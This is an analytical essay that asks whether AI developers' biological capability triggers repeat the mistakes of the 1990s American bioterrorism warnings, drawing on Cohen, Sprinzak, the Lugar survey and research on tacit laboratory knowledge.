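# Do AI biosecurity triggers repeat the mistakes of the 1990s bioterrorism warnings?

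## The bioterrorism warnings of the 1990s and today's AI capability triggers

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI ability. A developer must add safeguards once its model reaches that level, or once it cannot rule out that the model has. Several leading AI companies have adopted triggers for biology, promising stronger protections if a model might give serious help towards a biological weapon. Critics compare these promises with the warnings of the 1990s, when senior American officials told the public that terrorists would eventually attack with biological weapons. The officials believed this largely because the agents and the knowledge were becoming easier to get. By late 2026 no terrorist had carried out a biological attack on the scale those officials described.

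How well the comparison works depends partly on what the officials claimed, which was less uniform than the slogan that people remember.

### The alarm in Washington

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. According to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999), the attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500. It was the sect's third release of sarin in about a year, and an earlier one in Matsumoto had killed seven. Sarin is a chemical, and the sect's attempts with biological agents had failed. Still, a private group had for the first time used the kind of poison that armies stockpile, and many analysts concluded that terrorism had entered a new stage.

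The alarm grew as new information came out about the size of the former Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, and as inspectors in Iraq found how much of Saddam Hussein's chemical and biological work had stayed hidden. In *The Great Superterrorism Scare*, the political scientist Ehud Sprinzak (1998) named these two disclosures and the Tokyo attack as the three events that had persuaded policymakers a disaster was close, though he thought they were mistaken. The mood had changed quickly. In May 1991, Zanders recalled, President George H. W. Bush had felt secure enough to renounce any American use of chemical weapons, even in retaliation, once the treaty banning them came into force.

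In March 1998 officials from more than a dozen federal agencies met at the White House for a secret exercise. In the scenario, terrorists had released an engineered virus along the Mexican border, and hospitals ran out of vaccines and antibiotics while thousands fell ill. The New York Times reported the exercise on its front page a month later. President Clinton was also so struck by *The Cobra Event*, a thriller about a biological attack on New York, that he passed it to intelligence analysts for review.

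William Cohen, Secretary of Defense from 1997 to 2001, gave the best-known version of the warning. By the autumn of 1998, Sprinzak had quoted him as saying that the question was no longer if such an attack would happen, "but when." Cohen repeated this in a July 1999 Washington Post article, which described a pathogen crossing hemispheres in hours and infecting "unsuspecting thousands." The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Bad Medicine for Biological Terror* (2000) called the article the most alarming account yet of American vulnerability. *DOD Proliferation Report Updates Threat From Nuclear, Bio, Weapons* (Ellis, 2001) reports that ten days before leaving office, Cohen told the National Press Club that an attack on Americans at home with "these horror weapons" was a matter of when.

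On other occasions he was more careful. In *US Programme to Counter Weapons-of-Mass-Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, a March 1998 speech at the same club, Cohen (1998) noted that some people thought a chemical or biological catastrophe on American soil was inevitable, and answered that "nothing is inevitable until it happens." He said the same in a television interview that year, Frontline's *William S. Cohen*, but reasoned that as information spread and more countries experimented with biological weapons, "the probability is much greater that it will take place." When the interviewer asked about Russia, Cohen said the issue was less whether anyone there intended to make such weapons than "whether there is the capacity." AFP's *US faces 'quite real' threat of terrorist attack* (2000) reports that in May 2000 he called an attack on American soil with nuclear, chemical or biological arms within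 ten years a "quite real" likelihood, and added that there was "a chance" of it.

"When" predicts an attack, whereas "a chance" is compatible with almost any outcome, including no attack. But in each statement, the reasoning goes from the spread of means to the likelihood of use.

The officials had a theory of motive, though critics sometimes write as if they had none. *Statement of William S. Cohen* (2004), his testimony to the commission on the September 11 attacks, quotes the defence strategy he sent to Congress in January 1998. According to the strategy, violent religious movements had overtaken the older political ones, which had often avoided mass killing for fear of losing their supporters. "Zealotry creates the will," it said, and "proliferation provides the means." The September 2001 attacks bore out the claim about will, since al-Qaeda wanted to kill thousands of Americans, but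 it did so with hijacked airliners rather than biological weapons.

Not everyone who spoke publicly shared Cohen's confidence. A 1999 article in a journal of the CDC, the federal public health agency, called the likelihood of a biological attack "entirely unknown" and acknowledged that one might never come. It still urged the country to prepare, a position that does not depend on a forecast.

### What the warnings paid for

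The policy response began soon after the Tokyo attack. Clinton issued a directive on terrorism in June 1995 and two more in May 1998, which created new structures across the government and brought new funding. The Defense Department set out to train police, firefighters and medical crews in 120 of the largest cities, and had reached about 100 when it handed the program to the Justice Department in 2000. Cohen created ten National Guard teams to help local authorities after a chemical or biological attack. The Pentagon also ordered anthrax vaccination for 1.4 million active troops and a million reservists and civilians, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Poor Man's Nukes* (1998) reported.

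The sums are hard to add together because they cover different purposes. Cohen spoke in 1998 of nearly $4.5 billion for defence against chemical and biological weapons, much of which went to suits, detectors and vaccines for soldiers on the battlefield. Clinton asked Congress for $1.4 billion against chemical and biological attack in the following year's budget, as part of a $10 billion counterterrorism request, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Concerns Heightened*. Sprinzak, who thought the risk too small to justify the spending, warned that the cost could reach tens of billions of dollars over the coming decades.

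Some of these measures were useful whether or not terrorists ever struck. Linked public health laboratories also help in natural epidemics, as does monitoring emergency rooms for unusual patterns of illness, which New York began doing in 1998. But a vaccine against one rare agent repays its cost only if somebody uses that agent. The 1990s programme funded both kinds of measures, so not all the money was wasted even if the forecast was poor.

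Zanders, who directed chemical and biological warfare research at a peace institute in Stockholm, argued that a government that knows little about its possible attackers comes to define the threat by its own weaknesses, such as unprotected ventilation, slow detection, and unprepared hospitals. In his account, analysts collect every scenario that could exploit those weaknesses, merge the scenarios into one projection, and stop distinguishing what is possible from what is likely.

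### The record since then

Nine months after Cohen's last warning, someone did attack Americans at home with a biological agent. In September and October 2001, someone mailed at least four letters containing anthrax spores from Trenton, New Jersey, to journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters included the phrases "Death to America" and "Allah is great," which, a few weeks after September 11, suggested to readers that al-Qaeda was responsible.

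The FBI still could not say who had sent the letters when the Los Angeles Times (2005) wrote about the case in January 2005. The bureau eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US government's biodefence programme with access to its secure laboratories, was solely responsible. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors had charged him, so no jury weighed the evidence.

Taken literally, "not if but when" came true within the year, but the attack looked little like the forecast. Cohen had described thousands of sick people and an overwhelmed health system. He had also spoken of weapons spreading to fanatics and small groups, whereas the attacker, according to the FBI, was Ivins, a trained insider with legitimate access to a laboratory and its materials. On that account, his job had already given him the know-how, so he did not need it to become more widely available. The case therefore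 shows that a skilled person may want to attack, but it is weak evidence that easier access for outsiders leads to attacks.

The anthrax letters still had large political effects. Peter Bergen, a historian of al-Qaeda, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point journal on terrorism, that they shaped President George W. Bush's view of the danger after September 11 because they seemed to show that terrorists now had weapons of mass destruction and were using them. The fear that Iraq might pass such weapons to al-Qaeda then helped lead the United States into war in 2003, although Iraq had none.

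Bergen also reviewed terrorists' use of unconventional weapons over the following quarter-century. Al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off bombs laced with chlorine in 2006 and 2007. The explosions killed people, but the CIA officer who led operations against the network said the chlorine killed no one. The Islamic State, which for a time taxed a population larger than New York City's, developed nothing beyond crude chemical munitions. People with jihadist links in Britain, Germany and India tried or prepared to make a toxin, but none managed to use it. For comparison, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as the anthrax letters killed.

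By the autumn of 2026 there had been one lethal biological attack in the United States, which killed five people, a number of failed or interrupted plots, and a longer list of chemical attacks, most of which achieved less than the attackers had hoped. No biological attack by terrorists had caused mass casualties anywhere. Bergen titled his article a history of hype, but he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers that held earlier groups back. He finds the present warnings more credible because they come from the heads of AI companies rather than from politicians. That reason is weak on its own, since company heads also have an interest in how powerful their products appear.

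### The experts' numbers

Cohen's statements are hard to score because he attached no probabilities to them. In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent 132 specialists a questionnaire asking for probabilities. Cohen was one of the 85 who replied, a group of former ministers, generals, diplomats, weapons inspectors and scholars. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) gives the results without linking any answer to a name.

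Respondents to two questions estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities." For the next five years, the median answer was 10% and the average 19.7%, from 83 replies. For the next ten years, the median was 20% and the average 32.6%, from 79 replies. The averages were well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Of the 79 ten-year estimates, 32 were 40% or more, including four of 97% or higher. The questions did not define "numerous" or specify where in the world the attack would have to occur.

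No such attack occurred in the next twenty years. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) reviewed the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, and judged the experts' predictive ability poor across all four kinds of weapon it covered. On the biological questions, the record counts less against the experts than that verdict suggests. The median answer of 20% implied an 80% chance of no attack in the first decade. The survey didn't ask about a second decade, but if the risk stayed the same, the median answer implies a 64% chance of no attack in twenty years (0.8 × 0.8), and the average answer implies about 45%. The absence of an attack is therefore roughly what the typical respondent should have expected. It counts heavily against those who answered 80% or 90%, and against "not if but when" if the phrase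 implied that an attack would come soon.

There are also reasons not to rely on the survey as a measure of expert opinion at the time. Lugar said it was not a scientific poll. He and his staff chose the respondents, who cared about the subject. Of the 84, 66 thought their own country spent too little on stopping the spread of such weapons, and none thought it spent too much. Booker and colleagues found that on most questions, far more answers fell in the band beginning at 50% than in the bands around it, which suggests that many respondents simply wrote 50%. Those answers may be considered estimates, or they may be what people write when they do not know. Booker and colleagues also found that most later documents citing the survey repeat its numbers without Lugar's caution.

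### What a capability trigger is

Like officials in the 1990s, AI developers must decide how to act on a danger that has not yet materialized. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety policies that tie protections to what their models can do. These policies rely on if-then commitments, promises of the form "if a model can do X, then protections Y must be in place," in which the "if" half is the capability trigger.

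Suppose a developer has promised that if a model can give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, it will put stricter filters on dangerous biology questions and guard the model's files more closely against theft. A novice here is a person without hands-on laboratory training, although some company policies also count people with a basic science degree. In pre-release tests, a new model does very well on written questions about laboratory work, but nobody has yet observed novices using it in a laboratory. The developer therefore cannot rule out that the model could give a novice serious help. Because its promise covers abilities it cannot rule out as well as those it has confirmed, the developer adds the filters and extra security before releasing the model.

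The tests in this sequence measure the model's abilities, and the developer does not look for terrorists at any step. If the developer considers whether anyone would misuse the model, it does so earlier, when it decides which abilities are dangerous enough to need a trigger.

The dispute over such triggers uses three terms that need defining. *Intent* is a wish to cause mass harm with a biological agent, strong enough to lead to an attempt, so anger or idle talk about germs does not count. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain by practice or by working alongside others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a cook can follow a correct recipe and still fail the first time. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. If 20 people in 100 can complete a task using a search engine and 30 in 100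 can do it with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model may therefore contain a great deal of biological knowledge and still give little uplift, either because its users could have found the same facts elsewhere or because they needed something other than facts.

### The comparison as an argument

With these terms the critics' case can be written out in steps:

1. The officials of the 1990s inferred that attacks were likely from the fact that dangerous agents, and information about them, were available.
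2. That inference failed, because intent was rare and the skill to act on it was rarer.
3. AI capability triggers rest on the same inference, with a model's abilities in the place of available agents.
4. So the triggers are likely to mislead in the same way.

The evidence on the first step comes mostly from the public record of the 1990s. Cohen's remark that the wider spread of information made an attack more probable supports it, and so does Zanders's account of how vulnerability came to be treated as threat. The 1998 defence strategy complicates it, because its argument rested on a change in terrorists' motives as well as the spread of means.

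The second step explains the absence of attacks, which could have several causes. One is that few people wanted to use biological weapons. The evidence on this includes studies of what terrorist groups want and counts of the people known to have sought such weapons. Another is that those who wanted to attack lacked the skill. The evidence here comes from groups that tried and failed, above all Aum Shinrikyo, and from state programmes that had trained staff and large budgets. An AI system that makes attacks easier would change little if hardly anyone wanted to attack, but it might change a good deal if some people wanted to and could not. Governments may also have stopped attacks before they happened. Cohen told the September 11 commission that American and foreign agencies had broken up several non-biological plots in the late 1990s, including one to use chemical weapons in a Jordanian cinema.

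Two kinds of evidence bear on the third step. The first is the text of the company policies, which shows whether a company that sets a trigger is claiming that attacks are likely or only that a certain ability calls for protection. The second is a set of trials in which people attempt laboratory tasks with and without AI help. In the 1990s, "available" meant that a determined person could obtain an agent and read about it. If the trials show that a model also supplies part of what people used to learn only by practice, then a model's ability is different from availability in the 1990s sense, and substituting one for the other in the third step has to be justified separately.

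Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "mislead" means. An official who predicts an attack that never comes is plainly wrong, but a developer who adds safeguards against such an attack may have made no error, or may have kept useful answers from many honest biologists. Estimates of how many people would attempt an attack with AI help, and of the harm done by adding safeguards too early or too late, would help show which is the case.

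## The objection that few people want to attack this way

Large biological attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to commit one. Sprinzak argued this in 1998, and his case is strong partly because he accepted most of what the officials said about access to dangerous agents. He thought they had misunderstood terrorists. If he was right, a technology that makes biological weapons easier to build should change little, since difficulty was never the main obstacle.

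### Sprinzak's two propositions

He found two assumptions behind the warnings. The first, the "capabilities proposition," was that anyone with a college science education and access to modern biochemical technology could produce enough of an agent in a basement to devastate a capital city. The second, the "chaos proposition," was that the world after the Cold War was full of extremist groups, religious fanatics and "assorted crazies" eager to do it. He judged the first "largely valid" and the second "utterly false."

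He limited the concession to terrorists who could manage the risks of producing and handling the agent and also find an efficient way to spread it, which presumably excludes most people with a science degree. Still, he based his argument mainly on motive.

Most terrorists, he wrote, have political aims, such as independence for the Basque Country. They want sympathy from a large public and hope to live to benefit from what they do, and killing thousands of civilians would probably prevent both. He cited the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins, who had remarked that terrorists want a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. He also thought that people become terrorists slowly, through a long period of radicalisation and low-level violence, because they have to stop seeing the enemy as human before they can kill civilians. Terrorism is also nearly always the work of groups, which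 attract attention early by publishing their beliefs, committing lesser crimes and announcing what they intend. This gives the police time to find the dangerous ones.

Sprinzak did not claim that nobody would ever try. He described three kinds of people who might:

- **Apocalyptic cults** that feel persecuted and expect salvation through a final catastrophe, as Aum Shinrikyo did. Most cults that await the end of the world do not belong here, he noted, because they withdraw from society or turn to group suicide.
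- **Brutalised groups** that want revenge for a genocide or face destruction themselves. His example was the Avengers, about 50 young Jews who had fought the Nazis as partisans and who planned in 1945 to poison the inhabitants of four German cities.
- **Small cells and loners** who despise society, have no realistic political goal, and may misjudge the consequences of what they are doing.

Hamas and Hizballah were not on the list. Their leaders might hate the United States, but they wanted their movements to survive and understood that causing a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima would destroy them.

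Sprinzak doubted that the cells and loners would ever cause mass destruction, because he thought they lacked the technical ability. He did not say that they lacked the motive. The best-known argument from scarce motive therefore depends on scarce skill when it is applied to isolated, angry people without training, who are the people a capability trigger for novices is meant to cover.

Aum is also poor evidence for Sprinzak's claim that such groups are visible early enough to be caught in time, though he treated it as proof. The sect's leader, Shoko Asahara, had written about a coming cataclysm since the mid-1980s, and in October 1989 a Japanese magazine began a seven-part series on how the sect coerced its members. A lawyer who was pursuing the sect disappeared with his family the following month. Sprinzak blamed the police, who he thought had been too wary of interfering with a religion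 and had no precedent to guide them. But the sect remained free for more than five years after the series, which shows that warning signs can exist without anyone acting on them. The signs are also easier to pick out once an attack has shown which group mattered.

Later cases fit Sprinzak's argument less well. Dolnik (2008), in *13 Years since Tokyo*, reviewed the history of chemical and biological plots and found that the vast majority had come from individuals and groups unknown to the authorities, who "emerged seemingly out of nowhere." The anthrax letters of 2001 fit this pattern if the FBI was right that one government scientist sent them. But if most plotters were unknown, then the prominent organisations, which had the most money and members, had mostly avoided these weapons, as Sprinzak said they would.

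One of his forecasts was more accurate than the official ones. He expected the real danger to be a small incident, with perhaps a few dozen deaths, that set off a much wider panic. The anthrax letters three years later roughly matched that forecast.

He was also more candid about his evidence than the phrase "utterly false" suggests. Near the end of the article, he wrote that scholars and intelligence agencies had so far failed to work out what leads terrorists to seriously consider weapons of mass destruction. He proposed a three-year project to interview former radicals, some of whom were believed to have considered such weapons and rejected them. Much of the case for restraint in 1998 therefore rested on what terrorists had not done, which could have had several explanations.

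### The officials' theory of motive

Sprinzak's own quotations show that Cohen was not the only one with a theory of motive. The historian Walter Laqueur wrote of a "bewildering multiplicity" of terrorist and potentially terrorist groups. Senator Lugar warned that fanatics and small disaffected factions were gaining access to these weapons, and that the threat of overwhelming retaliation was unlikely to deter them. Both men were claiming that more people wanted to do terrible things and that the usual restraints no longer held them.

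Scholars called the general idea the "new terrorism." According to Dolnik, the debate about mass-casualty terrorism began with capabilities, especially the materials and expertise that might leak from the collapsing Soviet Union. Sceptics replied that mass-casualty weapons are hard to deliver and that terrorists have political reasons for restraint. Like Cohen's 1998 defence strategy, supporters of the new-terrorism account responded that religious movements had abandoned that restraint. An analysis published by Brookings (2016), a Washington research institute, similarly describes jihadist violence as "a sanctified activity that aims at massive change" and to some extent an end in itself, whereas other terrorists use violence to force concessions.

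The theory held that some groups now wanted to kill as many people as possible, and that they would turn to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to do it. September 11 supported only the first claim. *Hyperterrorism*, a short essay written in response to the attacks, notes that experts had long argued that religious extremism made the use of such weapons more likely, yet the hijackers "did not use WMD and did not need to."

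Not everyone had accepted the theory even before then. Tucker (2001) concluded in *What's New About the New Terrorism and How Dangerous Is It?* that terrorism differed little from its earlier forms, except that terrorists had become somewhat more likely to use an unconventional weapon. This claim is much weaker than Cohen's, and more than twenty years without a mass-casualty biological attack do not refute it.

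The officials' theory of intent was therefore partly wrong, because they moved too quickly from a group's wish to kill thousands to its choice of a particular weapon. An AI developer who says nothing about motive has not repeated that error, though leaving the question open may be a different one. Claiming that many people are waiting for the means to attack, however, comes close to the chaos proposition.

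### What it takes to count as intent

Much of the confusion arose because analysts after 2001 often treated quotations from al-Qaeda's leaders as proof of the group's intent. In 1998 Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons for the defence of Muslims a religious duty, and in 2003 a Saudi cleric wrote a treatise permitting their use against unbelievers. Dolnik took these statements seriously but thought they proved little, because a group might use a chemical weapon if it came across one and still be unwilling to build one. He wanted analysts to ask how much money and how many skilled people a group's leaders would commit, and how much risk of discovery they would accept. He also wanted them to ask why those leaders would spend years on an uncertain technology that might kill their own members when they could attack more often with weapons that already worked.

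Few groups had a good reason to choose poison or disease. In Dolnik's reading of the history, those that did more than talk about it were usually drawn to poison or disease for its own sake. Some radical Christian groups saw plagues as God's instruments. Certain environmentalist cults thought of disease as nature's way of removing a destructive species. Asahara wrote poems about sarin, and the Avengers wanted Germans to die as Jews had died in the camps. A group that has no such attachment and just wants to kill many people has little reason to choose a biological weapon.

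Even the people who chose such agents seldom wanted mass death. Dolnik found that most picked them because they were hard to detect or especially frightening, or because the group had temporarily lost the ability to fight by other means. In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult chose an incapacitating agent to influence a local election in Oregon; it made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

This is better evidence that few people want to attack this way than Sprinzak's general account of political terrorists, because it comes from people who tried, but there are only a small number of cases. The emotional attachment explanation is also partly hindsight, since a historian who already knows that a group sought poison will tend to notice its poems about poison.

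Dolnik still saw a danger. He argued that al-Qaeda's leaders had once wanted unconventional weapons mainly as a deterrent and would have weighed any use carefully. But by 2008 the movement was breaking up into small cells that took their ideas from the internet and answered to nobody, so the decision to use such weapons could fall to a few people who cared little about the consequences. No mass-casualty biological attack has followed since. It is hard to tell from outside whether the cells lacked the wish or the ability, and many of those that did attack used knives and vehicles.

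People were reading too much into their enemies' declarations before the debate about terrorism began. Mueller (2005), in *Simplicity and Spook*, examined American fears during the Cold War. Soviet leaders had said openly for decades that they meant to overthrow capitalism, and he thought it prudent to take them at their word. He thought Washington erred by overestimating both the damage the communist movement could do and the risks it would take. Someone can sincerely want a terrible outcome and still be unwilling to accept the risks of pursuing it.

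### Whether Sprinzak changed his mind

September 11 was a hard test of Sprinzak's claim, made three years earlier, that terrorists want to survive and win sympathy. He returned to the subject in "Revisiting the Superterrorism Debate," in the September/October 2001 issue of Foreign Policy. According to a critical article published in The American Prospect in the weeks after the attacks, Sprinzak suggested that the attacks were not "superterrorism," because the hijackers had used conventional means. The critic replied that an airliner in the hands of suicidal hijackers was in effect a weapon of mass destruction.

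On that account, he kept his thesis. This was also consistent with his 1998 definition, which reserved the word for the strategic use of chemical or biological agents to kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. But the definition defends only his forecast. The reasons he had given for restraint, above all the need for public sympathy, applied to killing thousands of civilians by any method, and al-Qaeda had ignored them.

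He may have seen the difficulty. In February 2002 he gave a talk at CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, listed as *Megalomaniacal Terrorism and Osama bin Laden*. A megalomaniac with a global following does not fit easily into any of the three profiles of 1998, so the title suggests a fourth, but it is not enough to show that he had withdrawn anything.

### Thousands of biologists and very few attacks

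The same objection now comes up in discussions of AI, usually with a comparison to trained scientists. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, pointed out that people with the skills for an attack do not necessarily want to carry one out. David Manheim, who runs a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, said most people don't want to do terrorism because "they're busy." More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, yet the anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history.

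At the current rate, about 250,000 people would graduate over 25 years. If a lack of knowledge were the only thing preventing biological attacks, one might expect more than one lethal case from a group that size. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that knowledge alone produces attackers.

This objection is a weaker answer to the worry behind capability triggers. Most of those graduates could not build a weapon either, since a doctorate in one branch of biology gives little practical skill in another. The Transformer reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, described getting lost in a public database of proteins. Scientists are also unusual, because they have spent years in supervised institutions and have careers to lose. Their restraint may be poor evidence of how a man in his thirties who is planning a mass shooting would behave. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of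 Anthropic, has made this argument in an essay. He suggests that people with the motive have seldom had the ability until now, and that AI could give it to someone who is malicious "but otherwise average." He worries that there are "potentially a large number" of such people.

This claim about intent resembles the one Lugar made in the 1990s, though Amodei presents it as a worry, which is more cautious than Cohen's "when." The record of people with doctorates does not refute him, because it shows how often skilled people turn malicious, and his argument depends on how many malicious people lack skill.

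Batalis did not claim that motive explains everything. She said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, whereas people who assess cyberattacks can learn from a huge sample of successes and failures. With so few cases, it is very hard to tell whether the barrier is knowledge or something else. That uncertainty applies to Sprinzak's explanation as much as to the official one.

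### Why terrorists prefer simpler weapons

The objection also has a more practical version, which applies even to terrorists without scruples. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that terrorists seldom innovate at the frontiers of knowledge. For attacks, they use what is cheap, easy and close at hand. They adopt new technology early when it helps them communicate, as with newspapers in the nineteenth century and social media in the twenty-first, because terrorism depends on an audience.

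Glazzard and colleagues draw on two earlier checklists to explain what makes a tool attractive. Together the checklists contain 19 features, including that a weapon should be reliable, uncomplicated, easy to obtain and safe for the user. Nobody has tested either checklist against data, as Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge, but a biological weapon would clearly score badly. A chatbot scores well on cost and ease of use, but it is only a source of help, and the weapon itself remains difficult and dangerous to make.

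The record of attacks fits this preference. On New Year's Day 2025, a supporter of the Islamic State killed 14 people in New Orleans by driving a truck into a crowd, which took almost no skill. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, also points out that operational mistakes can expose networks, alienate supporters and bring retaliation, so groups have good reason to stay with guns and bombs.

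Earlier warnings about new technology have also failed for this reason. In 2009 President Obama said that terrorism could come from "a few key strokes on the computer." Seventeen years later, according to Glazzard and colleagues, no one can confidently attribute a single destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. They also quote a claim from a 2025 review of research on terrorism and AI that it is "a matter of when, not if" terrorists will use AI as a weapon. Cohen had used the same phrase. The claim was about AI applications in general, though, and terrorists already use some of them for propaganda.

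Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, see "technological determinism" in such work, which they say tends to portray extremists as quick, skilled adopters of technology and governments as slow ones. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, adds that weapons programmes depend on social, political and organisational circumstances as well as information.

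However, the argument that terrorists prefer convenient methods is only partly about motive. Glazzard and colleagues explain terrorists' rare use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons mostly by the difficulty of making and deploying them. Reluctance based on difficulty lasts only as long as the difficulty does. If AI made a biological weapon cheap and dependable, the preference for convenient methods would start to favour it. Terrorists would then be held back only by reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as the fear of losing supporters or of harming their own people. Political movements have such reasons, but an isolated person who wants to die and kill others may not.

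CSIS also concedes that terrorists have often used existing technology creatively. The September 11 hijackers combined two familiar methods, aircraft hijacking and suicide attack, in a way that nobody had tried. The evidence on terrorists' use of AI has also been changing quickly. In May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues cited an unpublished paper by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists appeared not to be using generative AI and had little operational need for it. In July the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved biological weapons. In a sense it supports the argument from convenience, since the fighters were using AI to get better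 at what they already did, but it also shows that they are willing to use AI.

### Bergen's reason for taking the new warnings seriously

Peter Bergen, who ends his September 2026 history of failed warnings by taking the present ones seriously, gives more weight to skill than Sprinzak did. He thinks terrorists could not make true weapons of mass destruction because "the barriers to entry were so high." If lack of skill was the main obstacle, we can learn little from the failures of the past quarter-century about what would happen once that obstacle is gone.

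Bergen also has evidence that some terrorists are skilled. In 2006 he and a colleague studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had taken scientific or technical degrees. A later study of 335 militants found that engineering was by far the most common subject among those with a university education. Motive and technical training therefore overlap more often than the comparison with biology doctorates might suggest. But engineering is very different from microbiology, and the educated terrorists in Bergen's study, who wanted to kill many people and had some scientific training, still chose simpler weapons such as bombs and hijacked aircraft.

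As evidence about the technology, he cites Stanford scientists who announced in August 2026 that an AI program had designed 16 new viruses, which the team then made. None was a pathogen. He acknowledges that such work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. It shows what experts can do with AI, but not whether terrorists want to do the same.

However, Bergen says he believes the present alarm because AI industry leaders are raising it. He cites the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who said publicly in June 2026 that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures.

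Sprinzak would probably not have found this reassuring, because industry leaders were among the people whose warnings he trusted least. He thought vested interests, largely in business, were one reason so many people feared an unlikely event. He named a Canadian company that was selling a gas and germ detector and spoke of a multi-billion dollar market. Two members of a scientific panel that had endorsed a vaccine stockpile stood to profit from it, according to press reports, and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sat on the board of an investment firm that had bought the only maker of an anthrax vaccine. One consultant called the whole business "the latest gravy train." Terrorism consultants and government agencies would gain as well.

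One difference between the two cases helps Bergen. The companies Sprinzak described sold protection, so public fear increased demand for their products, whereas AI companies sell the product that people are being told to fear. Their warnings may bring regulation or drive customers away, and people are usually more believable when what they say could hurt them. But a company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful, which may please investors, and strict rules could burden smaller competitors more. It is hard to say whether these possible benefits to the company outweigh the risks.

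A vested interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Outsiders can check some of what the company heads say, because anyone with access to a model and a set of laboratory questions can compare its answers with those of virologists. They have no comparable way to check how many people want to start an epidemic. The heads of AI companies have no special knowledge of this either, whereas Cohen had intelligence agencies reporting to him. In a safety report on one of its models, quoted by Transformer, Anthropic acknowledged that it has "a limited understanding of the threat actors," partly because governments restrict the relevant information.

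## The objection that instructions do not give laboratory skill

Sprinzak doubted that many terrorists wanted to use biological weapons, but he largely accepted that someone with a college science education and modern equipment could make one. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has disputed the second point for more than a decade. She and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers. In her article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), she concluded that a programme can gather the information and expertise it needs and still fail.

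If she is right, capability triggers have a problem unrelated to motive. Even if a model answered every question a would-be attacker asked, the attacker would probably still fail in the laboratory.

In a January 2024 episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explained where she thinks the mistaken belief came from. A nuclear bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, so governments got used to judging a weapons programme by its materials. Biological equipment has many peaceful uses and is easy to buy, so analysts who judged biological programmes the same way concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. American intelligence officials were already saying this in the mid-1980s. Few people with first-hand experience were around to correct them, since the United States had ended its own biological weapons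 programme in 1969.

Even those people could misjudge the difficulty at first. Soon after the anthrax letters, she asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. Each time, he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know or another specialist they would need, and by the end he had decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted the same way.

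### What a protocol leaves out

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or formulas, from tacit knowledge, which includes skills they cannot describe or do not realise they have. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that even a very detailed protocol, the written procedure for an experiment, records only part of what its writers know because it leaves out their tacit knowledge.

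In one of her examples, from physics, Soviet scientists during the Cold War reported measurements of sapphire quality so much higher than Western ones that some Western scientists thought they were lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a former Soviet scientist showed a British laboratory how he greased the thread by running it behind his ear or under his nose, because skin oil worked better than animal grease. Even after seeing this work, the British scientists needed about a year to match his results.

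The story contains two kinds of tacit knowledge, which she distinguishes using the work of the sociologist Harry Collins. Philip Egert describes the distinction in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of her book with her reply. People could put the first kind into words, as with the tip about skin oil, but they usually notice it only when they work together. The second kind rests on unconscious habits or is too complicated to describe, and people learn it only through long collaboration. That may be what took the British team a year. An AI model can repeat a tip once somebody has written it down, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley complains that analysts who expect AI to overcome the barrier treat all tacit knowledge as a collection of such tips.

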